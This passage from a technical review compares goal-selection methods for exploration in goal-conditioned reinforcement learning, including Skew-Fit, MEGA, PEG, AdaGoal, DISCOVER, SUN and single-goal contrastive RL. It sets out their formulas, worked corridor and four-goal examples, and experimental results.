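| D | 1 | 0 |

Goal D is in a sealed room. The buffer contains D because one episode started there, but no policy can reach D from the current start.

The simplest selector draws a random visit from the buffer and commands the goal reached on that visit. It commands A in 60% of episodes, B in 30%, C in 9% and D in 1%. This mostly sends the agent back to the places it has visited most, and each new visit to A makes the selector more likely to choose A again.

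### Rarely visited goals

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), in *Skew-Fit*, made rare goals come up more often. Their method gives each stored state a weight of $p^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the state's share of all visits and $\alpha$ is a negative number. Common states already appear more often in the buffer, so the probability of commanding goal $g$ works out as

$$P(g) \propto p(g)^{1+\alpha}$$

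With $\alpha = -1$ the exponent is 0, so the selector commands each of the four goals in 25% of episodes. With $\alpha = -0.5$ the probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the visit counts, which gives 45% for A, 32% for B, 17% for C and 6% for D.

On a known map, a designer could get the same effect as $\alpha = -1$ by picking positions uniformly. Pong and colleagues wanted a method for camera images, where this is impossible because almost no array of pixels is a picture of anything the robot could see. Their agent trains a generative model, a network that produces new images like those it has seen and estimates how common each one is. After each round of practice, the agent retrains the model on the reweighted images and samples its next goals from the model. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the right correction if the density estimate is exact. Values closer to 0 work more slowly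 but depend less on the estimate.

This process converges to commanding every possible state equally often under certain conditions. The agent's final states must be at least as varied as the goals it pursues, which rules out a policy that ignores its goal. The agent must also have some chance of ending up in any state, which random actions provide if every state can be reached from every other. The density estimate can be rough. A small enough correction makes the goals more varied as long as the logarithm of the estimate correlates positively with the logarithm of the true density.

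The sealed room violates the second condition. With $\alpha = -1$, the selector chooses D in a quarter of episodes, no matter how often the agent fails to reach it.

Pong and colleagues first tested the selector with a policy that almost always reached its goal. In a building of four rooms, goals drawn straight from the buffer stayed near the start, while Skew-Fit soon spread them almost evenly over all the rooms. When the policy had to learn at the same time, Skew-Fit was the only method they tried that made much progress in steering a simulated four-legged robot through a labyrinth. They also trained a real robot arm from camera images without any reward for the task. After three hours the arm occasionally opened a door, and after five and a half it succeeded almost every time. With the same learning algorithm but no reweighting, the arm only began to open the door after five hours.

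Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) went further in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, MEGA, draws 100 candidates from the achieved goals and commands the rarest, aiming to raise the entropy of the achieved goals as fast as possible. As $p(g)$ grows, the entropy $-\sum p \ln p$ changes at a rate of $-\ln p(g)$ minus a constant that is the same for every goal. The value of $-\ln p(g)$ is 0.5 for A, 1.2 for B, 2.4 for C and 4.6 for D, so commanding the rarest goal should raise the entropy most.

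The calculation assumes that the agent visits whichever goal it is commanded to reach, which is false for D. Because the agent never reaches D, D remains the rarest goal and the bare rule commands it every time. Pitis and colleagues therefore first discard candidates with low critic values, using a cutoff that depends on how often the agent has recently reached its goals. If the cutoff falls between the critic values of C and D, the full method commands C.

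Commanding the rarest goal expands the explored area faster than commanding all goals equally often, because the rarest cells are usually at the edge of that area. In a square of 20 by 20 visited cells, only 76 of the 400 lie on the edge, so a uniform choice picks an edge cell 19% of the time.

In experiments with only three trained agents per method, Pitis and colleagues found that MEGA solved four tasks that ordinary hindsight experience replay did not. One was a version of pick-and-place with every goal at least 20 cm above the table. In another, the arm learned to stack two blocks without demonstrations. MEGA needed about a hundredth as much experience as the best earlier method to solve a point maze, and about a tenth as much to solve an ant maze.

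The stacking task also exposed a weakness. The table had no walls, and after about five million steps MEGA began commanding hard-to-reach goals off the table, and performance fell. A variant called OMEGA avoided this by gradually switching to the intended goals. It commands one of them with probability

$$\frac{1}{\max(K - 3,\, 1)}$$

where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the achieved goals cover the intended ones. While some intended goals lie outside everything the agent has achieved, $K$ is infinite and the probability is 0. Once $K$ falls to 4, the agent pursues only intended goals. Pitis and colleagues add that an agent left to set its own goals might also set unsafe ones.

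Skew-Fit and MEGA now serve mainly as baselines, but in most later goal-selection methods the agent still picks a goal it has already achieved, returns to it and explores further from there.

### What the agent can explore after it arrives

A rare goal can be a poor place to explore from, because it may be a dead end or an unskilled policy may not reach it at all. In *Planning Goals for Exploration*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023) therefore scored each goal by what is likely to happen when the agent pursues it.

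In their method, PEG, each episode has two halves. First the policy pursues the commanded goal $g$ and ends up in some state $s_T$. Then a separate exploration policy takes over. It earns rewards for reaching states where several learned models of the environment disagree about what will happen. PEG commands the goal that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_T \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)}\left[\, V^{E}(s_T) \,\right]$$

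where $V^{E}(s_T)$ is the return that the exploration policy can expect from $s_T$. To estimate this, PEG uses a world model, a network that predicts the next state and so works as a simulator. It runs the current policy in the simulator for each candidate goal and checks the exploration value of the state where the run ends. One simulated run per candidate was enough.

The commanded goal doesn't have to be one the agent has achieved, or even physically possible. In the straight corridor, PEG might command cell 20 because the simulated policy gets as far as cell 9 before it breaks down. In the bent corridor, the same command would leave the agent at cell 6, where it has nothing new to find. Commanding cell 0 would put it next to the unexplored passage, so PEG would choose that goal if the models make different predictions about what lies to the left.

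In tests with ten runs per task, PEG trained goal-reaching policies more efficiently than other ways of setting goals. A simulated ant learned to navigate a maze with one more turn than the maze in the MEGA tests, and a robot arm learned to stack three blocks. However, PEG depends on the accuracy of its world model, which has the least data about unfamiliar places.

### Goals the agent is unsure how to reach

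A goal can be familiar and still be hard to reach reliably. Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, proposed AdaGoal, which scores goals by uncertainty. It keeps an optimistic estimate $\mathcal{D}(g)$ of the number of steps to each goal and a measure $\mathcal{E}(g)$ of the agent's uncertainty about reaching it. The selector commands

$$\arg\max_{g}\ \mathcal{E}(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{D}(g) \le L$$

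where the designer sets the limit $L$. Easy goals have little uncertainty left, and very hard ones exceed the limit, so the choice tends to fall on goals of medium difficulty. At the beginning every goal appears to be one step away and passes the test. As data accumulate, the estimates rise for goals that are too far away, and the selector gradually drops them.

AdaGoal comes with a guarantee. The algorithm stops when no goal within the limit has an uncertainty above $\varepsilon$. With high probability, it then has a policy for every goal that the best possible policy reaches from the start in at most $L$ steps on average. Each of these policies takes at most $\varepsilon$ steps longer than the best one. The number of steps of experience grows as

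$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{L^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Tarbouriech and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For the straight corridor with $L = 20$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and three actions including a reset, the expression comes to about 500,000 steps before constants and logarithms, although the walk to cell 20 takes only 20.

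This version of the guarantee covers environments with a finite set of states, and a second version covers environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known functions. Both need a reset action that always returns the agent to the start, because without one the agent can need exponentially more experience.

The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. With neural networks, the agent trains several critics and commands the goal for which their estimates differ most, without an explicit limit on distance. Yang and colleagues explain why this can go wrong. If the agent can reach a goal, the estimates converge after a few visits. For a goal like D, they converge only after enough failures to lower every critic's estimate, and each failed episode produces no new data.

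### Goals on the way to a target

If the designer cares about a single target, much of the practice that these selectors command may be irrelevant. DISCOVER therefore adds a term for relevance. At the start of each episode it commands the achieved goal $g$ with the highest score

$$\alpha\left[\,V(s_0,g) + \beta\,\sigma(s_0,g)\,\right] + (1-\alpha)\left[\,V(g,g^*) + \beta\,\sigma(g,g^*)\,\right]$$

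where $s_0$ is the start and $g^*$ the target. $V$ is the average estimate of several critics and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their estimates. Each step costs 1, so $V$ is roughly minus the number of steps. The first bracket favours goals that the agent can achieve and goals whose difficulty it is unsure about, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues treat as a sign of novelty. The second favours goals that are close to the target or might be.

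In the straight corridor, suppose all the critics give the true distances, so they agree. The score of cell $g$ is then $-\alpha g - (1-\alpha)(20-g)$. If $\alpha$ is below one half, the score rises with $g$, and the selector commands the furthest cell the agent has achieved. If $\alpha$ is above one half, the score falls with $g$, and the agent stays near the start. DISCOVER sets $\beta$ to 1 and adjusts $\alpha$ during training so that the agent reaches about half of its commanded goals. If the agent fails too often, $\alpha$ rises and the goals become easier.

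Only the critics' estimates indicate which cells lead towards the target, and in the bent corridor they would probably rate cell 6 as the closest to cell 20. The uncertainty term could make the method choose cell 0 instead, but only if the critics' estimates for the route from there differ enough.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove a bound on the number of episodes $N$ before the target comes within the agent's reach. For a fixed $\alpha$ below one half it is

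$$N \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{D\,d^2}{\kappa^3}\right)$$

where $D$ is the shortest distance from the start to the target. The proof assumes that the true values are weighted sums of $d$ known features, that each episode gives a noisy reading of them, and that the goal space contains the shortest path from any goal to the target. It also assumes that practising a goal gives the agent at least probability $\alpha$ of reaching any other goal within a distance of $(1-\alpha)\kappa$.

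The bound does not depend on the size of the goal space. This is a large advantage in principle, because a space with ten cells along each axis has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. But the bound's assumptions remove much of the difficulty that a neural network faces. The network has to learn its own features, and its errors feed back into later estimates because it trains partly on its own predictions.

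The experiments are better evidence that the sense of direction can be good enough. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DISCOVER in ant mazes, robot-arm tasks and randomly generated point mazes, with ten runs per method. It learned to reach difficult targets much faster than MEGA, uniform sampling of achieved goals, a version of DISCOVER without the relevance term, and hindsight experience replay with the target as the only commanded goal. In the point mazes, the undirected selectors eventually succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed in more than three, while DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six dimensions.

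Replacing the learned sense of direction with straight-line distance, or with a critic trained on a point moving through the same maze, made exploration only slightly faster. Even with straight-line distance to a deliberately blurred target position, the agent solved point mazes that were too hard for the undirected methods. Standard algorithms that set no intermediate goals, including some with curiosity rewards, never learned even the simpler tasks.

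### Novelty multiplied by reachability

SUN returns to the problem of exploring without a target. Yang and colleagues combine the two columns of the four-goal example by dividing the successor value by the number of visits:

$$\text{SUN}(g \mid s) = \frac{V^{\pi}(s,g)}{n_g}$$

Goal A scores $0.9/60 = 0.015$, B scores 0.023 and C scores 0.056. D scores 0 because its successor value is 0, however rare it is. SUN therefore commands C. The selectors that need only the visit counts and successor values choose as follows:

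| Selector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the buffer | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Skew-Fit, $\alpha = -0.5$ | 45% | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| Skew-Fit, $\alpha = -1$ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| MEGA without its cutoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| SUN | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Adding the two quantities would not select C at any weight. If the score were $V + w/n_g$, a weight $w$ below about 0.92 would select A and a larger one would select D. Multiplication avoids this problem because a goal must do reasonably well on both quantities to score highly.

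SUN still trades distance against novelty at a rate set by the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal with half as many visits scores the same as one about 69 steps closer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, with exact values, SUN would therefore mostly filter out unreachable goals and rank the rest by rarity. In their experiments, the learned critic underestimated the value of distant goals, so SUN also favoured nearer ones.

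SUN can also change the goal in the middle of an episode. If nothing is random and the critic is accurate, the value of the commanded goal never falls as the agent approaches it. SUN therefore abandons a goal if its value drops below what it was when the goal was selected, and picks the best of 256 new candidates from the buffer. It also picks a new goal when the agent reaches the current one.

In continuous environments, exact states rarely recur, so SUN counts the stored states within a fixed radius of each goal. Because it updates these counts whenever a new state enters the buffer, looking them up for many candidates takes little compute.

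#### The tests

Yang and colleagues ran every method 20 times in nearly all of their 14 environments. Three were the gridworlds with sealed rooms, a trap and a narrow passage, and the others were standard control problems, mazes and a robot arm pushing a cube. The sealed-room gridworld has three rooms, and the agent starts in the third only 5% of the time.

For 13 of the environments, the researchers averaged each run's coverage and visit entropy over training. The table gives the mean of the middle half of these scores, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad runs. The table includes three altered versions of SUN.

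| Method | Coverage | Visit entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| SUN, adding novelty and reachability | 0.841 | 0.889 |
| SUN, reconsidering the goal at every step | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| SUN, choosing once per episode | 0.825 | 0.882 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Random action | 0.402 | 0.705 |

In the same environment, a SUN run had an 88% chance of better coverage than an AdaGoal run, 85% against DISCOVER and 93% against random action. For entropy, the figures were 84%, 86% and 90%.

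SUN's advantage varied widely between environments. In the harder ant maze, its coverage was 0.32, compared with 0.25 for DISCOVER and 0.19 for AdaGoal. In the three sealed rooms, SUN's entropy of 0.944 was barely above the 0.942 of random action, while DISCOVER (0.920) and AdaGoal (0.901) did worse than random.

Rival methods had the best score in 4 of the 26 comparisons. DISCOVER narrowly won two of these. AdaGoal had the best entropy when balancing a pole on a cart, and random action did on a swinging pendulum. To reach rare pendulum positions, the agent has to swing through the common ones many times, so better exploration makes its visits less even.

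The 14th environment was a lunar lander with an eight-dimensional goal space, too large for a useful grid. SUN had the highest entropy there on a measure based on distances between neighbouring states.

The comparison with the rival methods is somewhat uneven. AdaGoal ran in its neural-network version, without the distance limit that its theory uses. DISCOVER ran without the term that directs it to a target, so the results are weak evidence of how well it does the task it was designed for. Yang and colleagues found that DISCOVER commanded too many goals near the start and suggest that its fixed weight $\beta$ may be responsible. They tuned SUN's counting radius but no other setting of any method.

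#### Unreachable goals and altered versions

In the gridworlds with sealed rooms and with a trap, a version of SUN that scored only novelty commanded unreachable goals about eight times as often as one that also used reachability. AdaGoal and DISCOVER chose such goals clearly more often than any version of SUN in the table. SUN's mistakes came early in training, before its critic was accurate.

A version that scored only reachability never chose an unreachable goal, but it didn't explore, because the easiest state to reach is the current one. Scoring only novelty was enough in a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, but not in environments with unreachable goals.

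On average, adding the novelty bonus and reachability worked nearly as well as multiplying them, much better than the four-goal example would suggest. But the additive version failed completely in some runs of the hardest mazes. Its novelty bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, until reachability mostly determines which goal is chosen.

Choosing a goal once per episode did badly in the trap environment, because an agent that fell into the trap kept pursuing a goal it could no longer reach. This method outperformed the other versions in a small maze where most goals were close. The agent acts at random after reaching its goal, which works well when random steps lead somewhere new. Reconsidering the goal at every step avoided the trap problem but led to constant switching, because each new batch of candidates might leave out the current goal or contain a slightly better one.

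When the network processed states and goals with the same layers, it gave positive values to unreachable goals that merely looked close to the current state. Separate layers made the values much more accurate. The counting radius also mattered, because with a very small radius almost every goal has a count of one and the novelty signal disappears. In the eight-dimensional lander, only the largest radius that Yang and colleagues tried worked well.

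This problem is especially severe with camera images. Almost every image is unique, so nearly all counts are equal and SUN chooses goals by reachability alone. SUN also scores only the final state of a trajectory, so it may pass over a longer route through many new states. It can command only goals already in the buffer.

### When novelty is only noise

A selector that favours novel goals can also keep choosing goals that depend on things the agent cannot control. Suppose a screen in the robot's view shows a new random picture at every step. Every image that includes the screen is rare, so Skew-Fit and MEGA keep commanding such images, although no action can reproduce them. Pitis and colleagues avoided the problem by using goals such as block positions, which leave out the screen, but a designer who has only raw images can't do this.

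Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, used learning progress to separate useful novelty from noise. Their method groups images into clusters and tracks how much the agent's performance in each cluster has changed recently. If success at moving a block has risen from 20% to 40%, that cluster shows progress. A cluster of screen images that stays near 0% shows none, and nor does a task the agent has mastered. The method picks a cluster with high progress, and a novelty-based selector then chooses a goal within it. This considerably improved the novelty-based selectors in an image-based environment with distracting screen images. However, a cluster that is difficult but learnable also shows no progress until the agent first succeeds there, so it can initially look like noise.

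Images also make it hard to estimate how common a state is. Unsupervised contrastive goal reaching needs no density model for this. The agent trains its critic to tell whether a state $g$ really came after state $s$ in a recorded episode or is a random draw from the buffer. This requires no reward. A perfect critic of this type outputs

$$f(s,g) = \ln \frac{P(g \mid s)}{P(g)}$$

where $P(g \mid s)$ is the probability of drawing $g$ from the states that follow $s$, with later ones counting for less, and $P(g)$ is its share of the buffer. The numerator measures reachability and the denominator measures how common the goal is, so the ratio has the same form as the SUN score. If the numerators in the four-goal example are proportional to the successor values, the ratios for A, B, C and D are proportional to 1.5, 2.3, 5.6 and 0, and C again comes first.

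The ratio describes the behaviour that produced the data, which may be worse than the current policy. It is also hardest to learn for rare goals, because the critic has few examples of them. Yang and colleagues suggest using contrastive learning for SUN's reachability term but did not test it.

### Covering everything or heading for one target

A selector that tries to cover the whole goal space prepares the agent for goals that nobody has specified yet. It also doesn't need an estimate of which direction leads to the target. In the bent corridor, SUN would keep sending the agent back to cell 0 along with the other known cells, and eventually a random step would take it into the passage. The new cell would have one visit and a successor value close to 1 from cell 0, so SUN would soon command it, and the agent could work its way around the wall one cell at a time. DISCOVER might spend much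 longer at cell 6 because its critics wrongly estimate that cell to be the nearest to the target.

Coverage gets harder with more dimensions because the number of places to visit grows very quickly. This is probably why undirected selectors failed in the larger point mazes. Boundaries also matter. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that on an open table, some undirected methods did worse than commanding the target in every episode, because they spent their time on irrelevant positions. MEGA's drift off the table in the stacking task was a similar failure.

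The evidence favours DISCOVER when the target is known and the goal space is large, provided that the critics can learn a roughly correct direction. The SUN tests don't contradict this, because they measured coverage and left out DISCOVER's relevance term. Broad coverage is safer when the target is unknown or when the route to it first leads away from it.

Designers can also combine the two. OMEGA explores broadly until the achieved goals overlap with the intended ones, then switches to practising the intended ones. This avoids relying on poor early estimates of which goals lead towards the intended ones, but the agent still has to cover enough of the space to find the intended goals. DISCOVER uses such estimates from the beginning and relies on disagreement between critics to keep the agent exploring other routes. It can also average its score over several targets, which would suit a designer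 who knows roughly what the agent will have to do but not exactly which goal it will get.

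## Commanding only the final goal

Most goal selectors wait to command a target until the agent has some chance of reaching it. This makes sense with an ordinary critic, since hindsight experience replay that commanded the target in every episode learned far more slowly than DISCOVER. But with a different kind of critic, an agent can pursue one distant goal from the first episode and explore well without a selector.

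### A critic trained on what came next

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, introduced contrastive RL, in which the critic learns to tell real future states from random ones. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, called an embedding and written $\phi(s,a)$. A second network turns a goal into an embedding $\psi(g)$ of the same length. The critic's output is their inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

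$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)$$

To make a training example, the algorithm picks a step from the replay buffer and a random delay, with each extra step of delay $\gamma$ times as likely as the one before. The state that the agent reached after that delay is the positive example, $s^+$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it lies about 100 steps ahead on average. The negative example, $s^-$, comes from the future of some other step chosen at random. Training maximises

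$$\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,s^+)\big) + \log\big(1 - \sigma(f(s,a,s^-))\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the critic's output into a probability that the example is positive.

Suppose that cell 5 makes up 20% of the positive examples for going right from some cell, and 5% of the negative ones. If the algorithm draws equally many of each, 80% of the examples that pair this step with cell 5 are positive. The best output is therefore the one with $\sigma(f) = 0.8$, which is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. If going left leads to cell 5 in only 10% of the positive examples, its best output is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. In general, a perfect critic outputs

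$$f^*(s,a,g) = \ln \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

This is the ratio from the previous section with the action added. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that $p(g \mid s,a)$ is also the expected return when the reward is $1-\gamma$ times the probability of being at the goal on the next step. The contrastive critic is thus the logarithm of an ordinary critic minus $\ln p(g)$, which is the same for every action. The policy, or actor, is trained to choose actions with a high $f(s,a,g)$ for states and goals drawn from the buffer.

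The positive examples are achieved goals, so the method is a form of relabelling with the "future" rule. But it doesn't use the Bellman equation, and the designer doesn't have to say how close to the goal counts as success.

The critic describes past episodes with many different commanded goals, not the current policy. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy still approximately improves if there are finitely many states, the critic is perfect, and the algorithm discards any path whose probability under the policy differs by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ between the commanded goal and the achieved one. Under these conditions, the return can fall by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in one round of training. Since the return can't exceed about 1 with this reward, the guarantee at $\gamma = 0.99$ is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.005. Discarding examples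 sometimes made the results worse, and the main experiments left it out.

In those experiments, only contrastive RL learned to move an object from one bin to another. The researchers supplied the commanded goals and treated exploration as a separate problem.

### The same goal in every episode

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) changes only the goal commanded during data collection, which is always the target. The actor still trains on many goals from the buffer, and the critic trains as before.

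They had expected this to work badly, for two reasons. Until the agent reaches the target, the critic has no examples of it, so its outputs for that goal should be meaningless and give the policy nothing to learn from. The method also has no exploration mechanism, so commanding a series of goals that leads from easy ones to the target should work much better.

They tested it on four tasks. In three of them, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block from one bin to another, or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to find its way through a spiral maze. Random action never succeeded, in 75 million steps on each arm task and 40 million in the maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after the following number of episodes, averaged over five runs:

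| Task | Episodes before the first success | Episodes of random action without success |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 3,197 | 600,000 |
| Block into bin | 9,329 | 600,000 |
| Peg into hole | 15,895 | 600,000 |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 | 400,000 |

A second agent used the same algorithm but drew its commanded goals from a human-designed set of easy, medium and hard goals. It had considerably lower success rates on all four tasks.

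The single-goal agent learned simple skills first. On the arm tasks, it learned to move its gripper to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. Some of its behaviour had no obvious connection to the target, such as flipping the lid over or pushing the block far away. Once the agent was succeeding regularly, it moved the object to new positions less often, although nobody had programmed it to explore less. Different runs settled on different solutions. In one, the arm pushed the block against the side of its bin and flicked it across, and in another it lifted the block and dropped it gently.

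The choice of algorithm mattered a lot. Liu and colleagues also gave a single goal to SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, in three versions that used sparse rewards, hindsight experience replay or a detailed reward for progress. All three reached the goal rarely or never. A method that generates its own intermediate goals made progress only in the spiral maze. The tests did not include DISCOVER or SUN, so they don't show whether a good selector with an ordinary critic would do as well.

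To test whether the explanation was that a policy specialised in a single goal learns that goal faster, the researchers trained the actor only on the target as well as commanding only the target. Performance got worse, so training on the other goals in the buffer helps, even though the agent never pursues them while collecting data.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the inner product with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together, and single-goal exploration stopped being effective. They cut the batch size from 256 to 32 for both versions so that the larger network would fit in memory. The result suggests that the exploration comes from the embeddings, but it does not show how they produce it.

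### Why unexplored places attract the agent

Bastankhah and colleagues attribute the exploration to how closely states resemble the goal, measured by the inner product $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$, which they call the $\psi$-similarity of a state to the goal. High similarity attracts the agent, and similarity decreases along paths that fail to reach the goal. They give one theorem for the attraction and another for the decrease.

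The first theorem assumes that the embedding of a step is the average embedding of the states that follow it:

$$\phi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s_f)\right]$$

where $s_f$ is a future state drawn with the same random delay as the positive examples. Because an inner product with an average is the average of the inner products,

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\right]$$

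The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary return in which the reward at each step is the current state's similarity to the goal. An actor that maximises the critic therefore behaves as if it earned this reward, even when the critic's estimate of the chance of reaching the goal is useless. This answers the first objection. The derivation also requires separate embeddings for steps and goals, which may be why the single-network critic failed.

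It is less clear how far the assumption holds. Bastankhah and colleagues derive it in two idealised cases. In the first, the recorded trajectories share no states, and training gives a step and all the states after it the same embedding. The similarity is then equal all along a trajectory, so it can't guide the agent from one part of the path to the next. In the second, the embeddings spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the two sides of the assumption are only proportional, which still preserves the ranking of actions. Exact equality is impossible in general, because Bastankhah and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, and the average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1.

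The futures in the formula also come from the buffer. The theorem therefore describes an improvement on past behaviour. It doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the best route to similar states, or show that high similarity leads to anything useful.

The second theorem concerns how similarity changes. It applies to a loss called InfoNCE, which replaces the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. In the backward form, which *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) also uses, the critic has to identify which of $N$ recorded steps led to a given future state:

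$$\max_{\phi,\psi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\frac{\exp\left(\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top\psi(s_f^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\phi(s_j,a_j)^\top\psi(s_f^{(i)})\right)}$$

At the start of training, the network has learned nothing about time and all its embeddings are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. The theorem models this by starting each state's embedding as $c\,\psi(g)$ plus independent random noise, with the same $c$ for all states. It also assumes that $\psi(g)$ stays fixed, the goal is not among the visited states, the embeddings have many dimensions, the batch is large and the learning rate is small. With high probability, training then reaches an equilibrium in which every visited state has a similarity of 0 to the goal.

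This happens because a component that all embeddings share doesn't help the critic tell them apart. Suppose $c = 0.8$. The shared part adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to the inner product of every pair, matching or not. Since the embeddings have length 1, the part that differs between states can add at most 0.36 for a matching pair. Without the shared part, a matching pair could score 1 and an unrelated pair 0, which makes the matching pair much easier to identify. Each update lengthens the distinguishing part of the embedding, and scaling the result back to length 1 shrinks the part that points towards the goal.

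Together, the theorems suggest a cycle in which the agent visits states that look like the goal, rules them out and moves on to others. Once it reaches the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the steps that led there, and their embeddings move towards $\psi(g)$. This leaves a trail of high similarity for the agent to follow next time.

The proofs cover only part of the cycle. The second theorem describes where training ends up on a fixed dataset, but a real agent keeps adding states to its data. Bastankhah and colleagues point out that the theorem's symmetrical starting conditions fail as soon as the agent enters a new room, because the embeddings in the old rooms have already changed. A neural network also computes $\psi(g)$ with the same weights as every other $\psi(s)$, so training on visited states can move the goal's embedding too.

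The exact equilibrium in the proof also can't occur in the lookup-table experiments, because their embeddings have too few dimensions. At that equilibrium, the embeddings of unrelated examples are at right angles to one another and to the goal. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ vectors can all be at right angles to one another. The experiments used 16 dimensions, and even a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three disks has 27 states.

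There is no proof that the trail forms after the first success, and no bound on how long the agent takes to find the goal. The case for the whole explanation therefore depends on experiments.

### Removing the neural network

In their lookup-table version of the method, Bastankhah and colleagues store a 16-number vector for each state and update these vectors with the InfoNCE rule. The agent knows where each action leads, so it can look up the next state's vector directly. It chooses actions at random, with better ones more likely, according to

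$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto \exp\left(\psi(s')^\top\psi(g)/\tau\right)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\tau$ controls the amount of randomness.

One experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves a stack of disks between three positions and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the agent found the goal, the states it visited most came to have the lowest similarity, but afterwards the most visited states had the highest. The pattern held with three, four and five disks.

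The researchers then replaced the vectors with a table that held a separate number for the similarity of each state to each goal, and updated it with the same loss. With the table, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low even then.

The reason is probably that each entry in the larger table changes on its own. The entry for a state and the target can change only when the target appears in the training data, which never happens before the first success. A state's vector, by contrast, determines its similarity to every goal. When training separates the vectors of two visited states, it also changes how closely each resembles the target. Bastankhah and colleagues attribute the exploration to these shared, low-rank embeddings, in which a few numbers per state determine the whole table of similarities.

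In a third experiment, the researchers gave the agent an imaginary goal by setting $\psi(g)$ to a random vector that belonged to no state in a four-room maze. At first, all the embeddings lay close to this vector. During training they moved away until they were at right angles to it, starting with those for the room the agent visited first and ending with those for the room it reached last. The agent explored the maze broadly, then wandered at random once no state resembled the goal.

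In the earlier tests with a neural network, an impossible goal worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that the agent seemed to head for the goal, got stuck and left a fair number of states unvisited. The lookup-table result therefore does not guarantee full coverage when a network computes the embeddings.

### Why changing the goal can spoil the effect

Liu's second objection was that an agent should explore better with a range of goals than with one. To see why it didn't, Bastankhah and colleagues compared two ways of collecting data in the lookup-table version of the four-rooms maze. One agent always pursued the same imaginary goal, while the other got a new random goal vector at the start of each episode. The researchers initialised the embeddings of states in two small patches of the maze at right angles to the imaginary goal, so these states were unlike it from the beginning.

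The single-goal agent avoided the patches. The states it visited had to differ from newly discovered ones that still resembled the goal, which lowered the visited states' similarity to the goal. The agent with changing goals sometimes entered the patches, which added states with low similarity to its buffer. Its older states had to differ from these, and their similarity to the goal never fell close to zero. This agent often got stuck in small areas where the similarity remained slightly higher than elsewhere.

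This may explain why the human-made goals did worse in the robot tests, although the comparison used random vectors rather than sensible intermediate goals. The researchers also trained the single-goal method on data from other agents. The agent learned to solve the task consistently from data collected by another copy of the same method. It also learned to reach the goal from data collected by two classical exploration algorithms, but not reliably. The result therefore depends on which states the data contain, and the agent doesn't have to collect the data itself.

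### A resemblance to R-MAX

The classical algorithms were R-MAX and posterior sampling. R-MAX assumes that every unfamiliar state gives the highest possible reward and corrects this assumption as it visits them. The high similarity at the start of contrastive training has the same effect, because every state is a possible goal until the agent visits it and rules it out. Posterior sampling keeps a range of hypotheses about the environment and acts on one drawn at random. Once it identifies the true environment, it immediately exploits what it has learned. The single-goal agent similarly switched from exploring to exploiting after it found its goal.

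The comparison with R-MAX helps explain the method's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the method learns efficiently. R-MAX has a proof of efficient learning, and Bastankhah and colleagues leave open whether their method has one, even for lookup tables. In the worst case, the lookup-table version may have to rule out every state before it finds the goal.

They expect a neural network to avoid this by generalising in two ways. When training lowers a visited state's similarity to the goal, it should also lower that of nearby states. States physically far from the goal should also have embeddings unlike the goal's, so the agent never visits them.

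The second kind of generalisation is a danger in the bent corridor. The passage starts at the far left, so it is the part of the building furthest from cell 20 in a straight line. A network that generalises by position would give the passage a low similarity before the agent had been there. The agent would still leave the wall eventually if the similarity of cells 0 to 6 fell further, but the theorems don't guarantee this. Single-goal agents did learn to solve the spiral maze, which is some reassurance.

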